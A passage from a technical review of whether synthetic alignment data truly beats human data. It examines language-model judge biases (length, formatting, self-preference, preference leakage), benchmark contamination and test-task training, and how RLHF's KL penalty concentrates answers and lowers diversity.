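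Correcting for length may also remove some real quality, since a model may write more on prompts where it has more useful things to say. Length doesn't explain all of the differences between generators, because Feuer and Hegde found a threefold difference in length-corrected win rates. The 2023 win rates from Wang and colleagues, which closely followed the number of distinct tokens, were not corrected for length.

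Recent audits differ on whether judges still favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 at most. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer answer by 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points.

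Both audits used Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, so the choice of judges can't explain the disagreement. Ordinary answers differ in content as well as length, so the correlation between length and score may not show a length bias that appears when the content is the same.

### Formatting and tone

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style over Substance*, studied Arena-Hard, a judge-scored benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini compare models' answers with GPT-4's, both overall and on each of five criteria. The overall scores nearly matched the scores for style and completeness. The top model, a Llama 3 8B trained on Magpie and then with DPO, scored 67.8 overall, 72.8 for style and 73.9 for completeness, but 54.4 for correctness and 17.0 for conciseness, where 50 means level with GPT-4. The close match doesn't prove that style decided the overall verdicts,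 because the judge gave all the ratings together and a general preference for one answer may have influenced all of them.

Their next experiment gives better evidence about causes. They introduced one kind of flaw at a time into all of this model's answers and had the judge score them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. Making the answers as repetitive as possible, without synonyms or unusual words, lowered it by 8%, so this judge hardly penalised a loss of variety within an answer.

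These flaws weren't equally large, since sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected one fact. GPT-4o-mini was also a poor judge of correctness. On JudgeBench, which consists of pairs of answers where one is objectively better, Norman and colleagues found that it chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 96% of the time. Current judges may therefore penalise factual errors much more heavily than GPT-4o-mini did.

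Feuer and colleagues also compared judge scores with results on 19 benchmarks that have known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after SFT on three datasets, with and without DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (judge-scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
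| Tülu mixture, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Magpie, which is wholly synthetic, scored four times as high with the language-model judge as the Tülu mixture, which includes human-written answers, but lower on all three groups of exact-answer tests. DPO then more than doubled Magpie's judged score while lowering its world knowledge score. DPO also raised safety by five points, so the judge was not rewarding style alone.

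Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with these concrete measures, a stronger claim than some of their own figures support. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with two large collections of exact-answer tests. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated somewhat more strongly with the same collections, at 0.68 and 0.65. All four figures are imprecise because they are based on only eight models.

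A cleaner test of formatting presents the same content in two layouts. When Soumik paired answers in markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) with the same answers in plain prose, four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. The margin was 76 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, but 10 for GPT-4o. Every judge except Llama 3.3 had a larger bias for markdown than for length. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs, a tiny sample, chose markdown 57% of the time on average, well below the 73% to 97% for the four judges. Student models copy formatting closely, as the counts of bold type in Feuer and Hegde's experiment showed, so formatting is a well-documented way for a generator's style to influence a judge's verdicts.

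### Self-preference and familiar text

A model acting as judge may also favour text because the model itself wrote it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by humans. All three favoured their own, most strongly when the alternative was human-written.

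Differences in quality can't fully explain the models' preferences between their own summaries and each other's. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had agreed on which summaries were better, the rates at which they preferred their own would have added up to 100%, but they added up to more. The experiment has no such check for the human-written summaries, because no people judged them. The models' summaries may have been better than the human ones, so the evidence of self-preference is weakest for the comparison between model and human writing, which matters most to synthetic data.

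*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, which went straight to the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings.

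The 52-point difference probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and many of its losses may have been narrow. Even an unbiased judge would tend to err in GPT-4's favour if it made some mistakes but could tell which model's answers were usually better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem by holding the model under test fixed and changing the judge. They used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge saw its own answers, so the same-family judge was always a different model from the one under test. Over 9,312 judgements, a model received 55.1% support from its own family's judge and 48.3% from the others, a difference of 6.7 points when calculated before rounding. The difference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting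 for human ratings of the answers did not reduce the difference, although the two raters agreed only moderately.

Judges may prefer text from their own model family largely because it is familiar. Such text was more predictable to them, with a perplexity of about 2, against 4 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added perplexity to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. Wataoka and colleagues had earlier found that most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. The judge's own training may also matter. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that self-preference depends on both the style of the answers and the data used to turn the judge into an assistant.

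Low-perplexity answers are also often easier to learn from. Training on familiar text could therefore raise a student's score in two ways, by teaching it more and by making its answers more familiar to the judge. A judge-scored benchmark alone can't separate the two effects.

### Judges related to the generator

*Preference Leakage* (2025) is the most direct test of what happens when the same model generates training data and judges the models trained on it. Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then trained a separate student model on each set of answers. They used base models as students so that earlier chat training could not interfere. Each generator then judged comparisons between the students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

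The leakage score takes a student's win rate when judged by the model that generated its training data, subtracts its average win rate across the two judges being compared, and divides the difference by that average. If the average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means the student wins 61.8% of comparisons under its own generator and 38.2% under the other judge. For Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Results were similar for the larger Qwen2.5 14B students.

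The score detects only preferences on which two judges differ, so the near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't show that they were unbiased. If both favour bullet points, for example, their shared bias cancels out. All the students in the main experiment also learned from synthetic answers. A preference shared by most judges would raise these students' marks above those of students trained on human answers, and the score would not detect it.

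Leakage was much smaller when the generator and judge were related but not the same model. The table shows results for Mistral students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, except in the second row, where a fine-tuned Mistral model generated the data.

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
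| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also depended on the training method. When the related model supplied only preference labels and the student learned from them through DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. This suggests that the problem comes mainly from synthetic answers and much less from synthetic labels. When Li and colleagues mixed synthetic answers with human-written ones, they found that leakage grew with the synthetic share and that there was no safe threshold.

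Another model rewrote the students' answers before judging, to test what the judges were responding to. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing stylistic habits lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. The judges did little better than chance when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the writing did carry clear traces of the students' generators. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

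The effect on public rankings seems to have been modest. Three Vicuna models trained on ChatGPT's answers ranked on average only 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, than in human voting.

Results with newer models are mixed. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on dental-hygiene coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of their five judges met the criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. The study used 200 test scenarios and no expert grading, so it is only weak evidence that the bias has gone. *CoEval* (2026) reports that excluding judges from the same company as the tested model did not change its results, and *PADMÉ* (2026) found no consistent self-preference among models that evaluate AI agents.

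*RankJudge* (2026), by contrast, found a clear effect when it tested how well 21 models judge conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written and seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus ranked third on its own and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The other judges' ranks barely changed. These results are about how judges perform on material they wrote, so they don't show that models trained on their output would gain.

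### Marking against a rubric

Many newer benchmarks replace the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, first tested rubric marking on tasks where a program could check every mark. On LiveCodeBench, the judge decided whether a program would pass each of a set of tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and some judges showed no self-preference. A model that misunderstands a problem may repeat the mistake when it marks its own solution, so this bias need not come from style.

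On IFEval's simple instructions, the bias was mostly small and uncertain. Rubrics also produced less self-preference than direct comparisons between two answers.

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria. With a majority vote of five judges as the reference, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. GPT-5 marked down GPT-oss 120B, a model from the same family, by 1.5 points. A student is at best from the same family as the judge, so a judge's bonus for its own answers may overstate the bonus it would give a student. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it, and that perplexity predicted the bias less well than answer length or the judge's ability to recognise its own text.

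### Agreement with people, and people's own biases

Defenders of model judges point out that the models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites an early finding of this kind, in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The small check by Banerjee and colleagues had a similar result.

In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the 21 judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, although they attribute the gap to it. If chance agreement were 50%, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, and kappa probably includes them, so judges may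 often pick a winner in those pairs. Small stylistic preferences could matter most there.

A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still be far off on the win rate between two models. If it disagrees with them on 20% of pairs, the win rate is unaffected when the errors balance, but it is off by 20 points when they all favour the same model. GPT-4's errors nearly balanced over UltraFeedback's test sets combined, but not within each one.

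People reward style as well. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people prefer more assertive answers and give too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency in their overall preferences. The designers of AlpacaEval originally didn't correct for length because human raters, like the model judge, favored longer answers. By the time of the length-controlled version, Dubois and colleagues had concluded that developers could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't work on people. Human votes are therefore an imperfect check on a judge, since it can predict them well while sharing some of the voters' mistakes.

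Style can also be part of an answer's quality. Someone looking for career ideas may find a list easier to use than a paragraph, and a longer answer may cover more. All five of Soumik's judges correctly preferred a complete answer to a shorter, cut-off version at least 88% of the time. A judge's preference for markdown is harder to defend when it is much stronger than readers' own.

### How much of the synthetic lead judge bias could explain

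Length bias could in principle account for all of ShareGPT's 35.5-point lead over the human mixture on AlpacaEval, since GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 41 points higher when it was asked for detail than when it was asked to be concise. A preference for tidy formatting could add to the effect. The judge, GPT-4, was in most cases only related to the chatbots that wrote ShareGPT's answers, not the same model, and that relatedness could account for much less of the lead. At an average win rate of 50%, the leakage scores for models of the same family amount to one to five points, and the family effect in the four-family experiment was about seven points.

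Bias could have had an effect as large as these figures, but its actual effect was probably smaller, because human raters in the same study also found a large benefit from model-written data. OpenAssistant's long, volunteer-written answers had a high win rate, which suggests that the judge was responding more to length and completeness than to machine authorship.

Judge bias is a less convincing explanation for the early gains from cheap synthetic preference data. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, the judge came from a different company than the models that made the data, and the gains on helpfulness came with shorter replies. The scores could still have been inflated if the judge and those models favored the same formatting.

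Bias in a language-model judge cannot explain results obtained without one. Programs marked the mathematics results, where model-written solutions did better, and people rated harmlessness, where AI labels did better. Ashok and May's results, which favoured human data, didn't depend on a language-model judge either.

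## Overlap between training prompts and benchmark questions

A program that checks final answers can't favour bold headings, but it gives full marks to a model that has already practised on the questions. Training prompts can overlap with a benchmark to four degrees:

- Copied items. The training data contains a test question word for word.
- Paraphrased items. The MATH test asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and MATH's own training set asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.
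- The same task type. Both contain school mathematics problems, for example, or instructions with a word limit.
- The same answer format. Both require a choice among four lettered options, perhaps on unrelated subjects.

Strictly speaking, only copied and paraphrased items are contamination, because they give away the answers to particular test questions. Practice on a task type or format can also help with questions the model has never seen. Some cases are hard to classify. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe a GSM8K training problem about Diane's age that has the same structure as a test problem about Emil's, but different names and numbers. They leave open whether this counts as contamination.

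### Why generators write prompts like those in benchmarks

Many methods for writing synthetic prompts start from examples. Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca, prompts a model with a few tasks from a small human-written pool and has it write more like them. If the pool resembles a benchmark, the whole dataset probably will too.

The generator's training data may also have included the benchmark. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's training data contained 25% of HumanEval. When asked for a Python exercise, such a model could produce a reworded HumanEval problem without anyone intending it. This is hard to prove in a given case because some exercises, such as adding the numbers from 1 to n, are so common that a person might write them independently.

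Developers also target specific benchmarks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes targeted synthetic data as the most common way to improve how well a model follows precise instructions. The developers of Nemotron-4, for example, combined synthetic instructions with the types of requirement used in IFEval. IFEval has no training set, so *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) creates a synthetic one. Some datasets are now standard preparation for a particular test. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) pairs Magicoder with HumanEval, MetaMath with GSM8K, and a synthetic instruction dataset with IFEval.

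AlpacaEval's prompts come from five earlier test sets, some of which have the same origins as well-known training data.

| Source of test prompts | Number | Share of 805 | Training data with the same origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct evaluation | 252 | 31% | Alpaca, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca (synthetic prompts and answers) |
| OpenAssistant | 188 | 23% | OpenAssistant (human prompts and answers) |
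| Koala | 156 | 19% | None |
| Anthropic | 129 | 16% | HH-RLHF (human prompts and labels) |
| Vicuna | 80 | 10% | None |

The same team wrote AlpacaEval's 252 Self-Instruct test prompts and the 175 examples used to generate Alpaca, so Alpaca is related to nearly a third of the benchmark. Human datasets are related to more of it, 317 prompts or 39%. These relationships did little to predict the 2023 win rates. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same prompts, yet GPT4-Alpaca's win rate was almost three times as high. ShareGPT had the highest win rate, though it has no direct link to any of the benchmark's five sources. Its prompts do come from chatbot users, so they broadly resemble AlpacaEval's as requests that someone might really type.

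### Paraphrased test questions

Yang and colleagues tested how much training on paraphrased benchmark questions can raise a model's score. They had a strong model such as GPT-4 reword the questions in three benchmarks, then trained small models on the reworded versions. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. After training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions, Llama 2 13B still scored 80.9% on the English test.

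Developers usually screen training data for runs of words that also occur in a test. A filter that looked for ten-word runs caught none of these paraphrases, partly because the researchers had the model try again whenever a filter detected its rewording. The result shows that paraphrases can escape such filters, but not how often ordinary ones do.

Yang and colleagues' alternative method finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them rewords the question. They applied the method to public datasets, including samples of code collected for pretraining.

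| Training data | Who wrote it | Test | Training examples | Test items with a near-copy | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (sample) | People | HumanEval | 500,000 | 31 | 18.9% |
| RedPajama (GitHub sample) | People | HumanEval | 1,625,000 | 14 | 8.5% |
| Rosetta Code | People | HumanEval | 4,260 | 4 | 2.4% |
| CodeAlpaca | text-davinci-003 | HumanEval | 20,000 | 21 | 12.8% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | Models | HumanEval | 78,300 | 13 | 7.9% |
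| MATH training set | People | MATH | 7,500 | 79 | 1.6% |
| FLAN CoT | People | MMLU | 184,000 | 76 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | Models | MMLU | 143,000 | 75 | 0.5% |

Yang and colleagues warn that synthetic data may introduce contamination unnoticed, but in their figures it is not clearly more contaminated than human data. Human-written code has the highest share of matched benchmark questions in their table, and the human and synthetic datasets checked against MMLU have about the same share. CodeAlpaca, which is synthetic, does have about 17 times as many matches per training example as The Stack, which is human-written. But Rosetta Code, where volunteers post solutions to standard programming tasks, has nearly as many per example as CodeAlpaca, though this is based on only four matches. Collections of short exercises may be more likely to repeat HumanEval's exercises, whether people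 or models wrote them.

CodeAlpaca was part of the human and GPT mixture that beat the human mixture on HumanEval in 2023. The near-copies may have contributed to that lead, but they weren't necessary for it, since GPT4-Alpaca alone scored slightly higher than the human and GPT mixture.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) removed prompts that overlapped with test questions from the training data for Tülu 3, a family of open models. They flagged a test question if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token runs shared with a single training prompt. They removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, because of overlap with the MATH benchmark, and 5.4% of a sample from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, because of overlap with their safety tests. Several rounds of removal lowered performance only slightly, so shared wording accounted for little of the scores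 for this mixture.

Paraphrases of benchmark questions may have remained among the training prompts. Lambert and colleagues tried matching by meaning but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. More recent projects combine several methods. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning.

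### Broad and narrow imitation of ChatGPT

Overlap in task type can matter a lot even when no question is repeated. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested whether open models trained on ChatGPT's answers were catching up with ChatGPT. The researchers trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations from ShareGPT and two other sources. Crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts, after the researchers had removed any that closely resembled the training prompts. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

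On exact-answer benchmarks (MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, which tests facts found in Wikipedia), the trained models did no better than the base models and sometimes did worse, even with more data. They had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained model did so 81% of the time.

The researchers then made a dataset for Natural Questions alone. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from its validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and asked for more like them, in lower case and with answers of just a few words. This gave them 6,000 new examples.

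| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow dataset closed 7 points of the 13B model's 11-point gap. The broad dataset lowered the score, even though its prompts were very varied and written by many users. The model is very unlikely to have learned many of the test's facts from 6,000 other questions. It more likely learned to give only the answer, since Natural Questions counts only exact matches and training on ChatGPT's conversations leads a model to reply in paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues similarly see fine-tuning as a way to get a model to use knowledge it already has.

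They concluded that models trained by imitation learned style but little ability, and that closing the gap would take better base models or an unwieldy amount of imitation data. This was too sweeping even in 2023. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on a larger version of ShareGPT, its MMLU and GSM8K scores rose well above the base model's. The later experiments with mathematics solutions by GPT-4 and QwQ showed that a model can learn a good deal of reasoning ability from small amounts of the right data.

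Later results give more support to the emphasis on base models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, trained mostly on model-written answers, averaged 65.1 over 12 tests, against 64.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, a much stronger base than the original LLaMA. Its developers had also chosen training data for the skills that those 12 tests measure.

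### Practising the task and its format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much such preparation affects comparisons between models. They fitted a formula to the scores of 56 base models:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

C is the amount of computation used in the first stage of training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. By then, developers had begun to describe adding instruction data and test-like questions to the first stage of training. θ is the newer models' lead over older ones at equal computation, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

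The researchers then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

Answer format alone could produce such a lead. ARC and HellaSwag, which test science and common sense, are usually scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under that method. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's layout, with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Conversely, their lead on MMLU vanished when its questions were scored as continuations. Memorised test questions are therefore an unlikely cause, because memorisation should have helped in either layout.

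The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because solving 600,000 problems may teach a model mathematics as well as test technique. The older models may have caught up by gaining mathematical ability that the newer ones already had.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training for a test's task malpractice. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in high-altitude Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage but was open to everyone. The equivalent for alignment data would be to give models trained on human and synthetic answers the same task practice before testing them. The 2023 comparisons did not do this, so a difference of a few points on MMLU between two datasets could reflect how many multiple-choice questions each contains.

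### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval tests 25 types of requirement, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 example instructions that covered all 25, then had GPT-4o write new ones, each from the viewpoint of a different invented persona. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, producing 29,980 pairs of instructions and answers. Lambert and colleagues made similar persona-based datasets for mathematics and coding.

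They also set aside a second group of tests and did not look at its scores while developing the models. This group included a set of 52 new types of requirement, DeepMind Mathematics and the coding test BigCodeBench. The table shows the 8B model's scores after SFT, with and without parts of the training data.

| Training data | IFEval | New requirements (held out) | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics (held out) | HumanEval | BigCodeBench (held out) |
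|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 86.2 | 11.5 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 84.5 | 10.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 86.0 | 8.8 |

The persona data added 19 points on IFEval but none on the new requirements. The mathematics data added 8 points on MATH and 9 on the held-out mathematics test. Both datasets targeted particular benchmarks, but only the mathematics data also improved scores on a different test of the same skill. This may be because the mathematics data was much larger and drew on several sources, whereas the persona data repeated the same 25 types of requirement.

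Pyatkin and colleagues later published IFBench, which applies 58 new types of requirement to 300 prompts from users. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 on IFBench. The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting. Difficulty must account for some of it, since IFBench includes requirements, such as writing two statements for every question, that would be hard even for a model trained for neither test. Removing the persona data from Tülu 3 provides better evidence of overfitting, because only the training changed.

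Training on more types of requirement also helps models meet types they were not trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues took Tülu 3 8B from before its final round of reinforcement learning and trained it on IFEval's types of requirement plus 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. A program rewarded each answer that met its requirements. The IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. In further experiments, more types of requirement, and a wider range of numbers within each type, generally gave better results. In this case, more diverse training prompts raised the score on a benchmark that developers had not yet prepared for.

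This training lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%, and GPT-4.1 rated its answers lower than before when judging them without regard to the added requirements. Asked to solve a problem about a flower shop while including certain keywords, one over-trained model just repeated the keywords. Adding a reward model's score to the reward brought the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 31.6%, but the IFBench score was then only 30.

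Targeted data is still legitimate, because a model that has practised writing three paragraphs is more useful to someone who asks for three. But the IFEval score misleads readers who take it as a measure of how well a model follows instructions in general. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests that assumption by altering IFEval's 541 prompts, and *LIFT* (2026) describes IFBench as a corrective to overfitting.

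### Overlap in human data

Human data can have the same advantage. CoT, the human-written collection that did best on GSM8K in the 2023 comparison, includes GSM8K's own training problems. Its lead over ShareGPT on that test therefore comes partly from training on similar problems. Ashok and May's human examples also came from the same sources as the test questions.

When two datasets use the same prompts, overlap between those prompts and the benchmark questions can't explain a difference in scores. The human and model-written mathematics solutions shared their prompts, and AlpacaFarm's two sets of labels nearly did. Overlap remains a possible explanation where the prompts differ, as they do between ShareGPT and Dolly or between UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

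Few studies measure how much overlap with benchmark questions affects scores when synthetic data outscores human data. That would require checking a human and a synthetic alignment dataset for overlap with the same method, removing the matches from both and training again. Yang and colleagues counted near-copies in each dataset but did not test how they affected a model's score. Lambert and colleagues retrained after removing overlapping prompts, but on a mixture of human and synthetic data.

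## Why an average score can rise as diversity falls

Most of the benchmarks in these comparisons score one answer per prompt and average the scores. That average can rise as a model's answers become more alike, even if the judge is fair and the training data contains nothing like the test questions.

### One answer per prompt

Suppose a model could answer the career prompt in several ways. If p(y) is the probability that it gives answer y, and s(y) is the score for that answer, then:

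expected score = sum of p(y) × s(y)

A model's average score weights each answer's score by the probability that the model gives that answer. Moving probability from any answer to a higher-scoring one raises the average, which is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this for training that maximises reward with no penalty in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and call the result almost trivial. In their example, 51% of labellers prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, and the trained model gives the first answer every time.

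Now suppose that 60% of users want style A, a list of ideas, and 40% want style B, an encouraging paragraph. Nothing in the prompt reveals which kind of user is asking. If the model gives A with probability q, the share of users who get what they want is:

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

If 60% of users prefer answers in style A and 40% prefer style B, a model that always answers in style A satisfies 60% of them. A model that uses each style as often as users prefer it satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because many users get the style they don't prefer. Showing every user one answer in each style would satisfy everyone, but a benchmark that scores one answer per prompt can't measure that.

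This could give synthetic example answers an advantage, so that losing diversity raises a score as well as going undetected. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in its training data. If 60% of users prefer lists and 60% of human-written answers are lists, a model trained on those answers will satisfy about 52% of users. If a single generator writes all the answers as lists, the trained model will satisfy about 60%, though no individual answer is any better. With a judge that always picked lists, the model trained on synthetic answers would score 100% and the one trained on human answers 60%.

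Uniformity helps only if the generator produces the more popular style. A model that always gave B would satisfy 40% of users, 12 percentage points fewer than the mixture. The argument also applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't justify answering questions about careers and mortgages in the same layout unless that layout scores best on both. Some of the advantage disappears if the tester sets both models to choose their most probable token at every step, since the mixed model may then always give A too.

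The argument fails when a model gets several attempts and only the best counts. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of programming problems and method B solves the other 40%. A model that always uses A solves 60% however often it tries. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time solves 52% with one attempt, 76% with two and 96% with five. Repeated sampling alone doesn't reward variety, though. Du and colleagues made 64 attempts at each competition problem but averaged the results, so their score was still a weighted average.

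One method in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) does benefit from variety. The researchers drew 1,024 answers to each prompt from an SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. With human labels and human judges, this raised the win rate against text-davinci-003 from 44.3% to 50.7%. They made the sampling more random than usual because more varied answers helped, and choosing among 1,024 identical answers would have gained nothing.

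### What the KL penalty preserves

RLHF doesn't maximise reward alone, because it also applies the KL penalty, with strength β. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. Solving for π gives the solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO:

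π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full derivation. For any two answers, Z cancels:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The table gives these odds for two answers that start out equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 split among labellers corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41.

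| β | Odds of A to B, reward gap of 1 | Odds of A to B, 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 640 million to 1 |

At a β of 1, the trained model reproduces the labellers' split, but smaller values turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. *AlpacaFarm* used 0.1 for DPO and 0.02 for PPO with human labels. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1.

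The starting model also matters. Suppose it gives A 99% of the time, but 60% of people prefer B. After training with a β of 1, it still gives A 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". When they compared random pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B, Llama's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But these were probabilities of exact texts, and such probabilities shrink rapidly with length. A style or an opinion can be expressed in thousands of wordings, so the odds between two opinions may be less lopsided than the odds between two texts.

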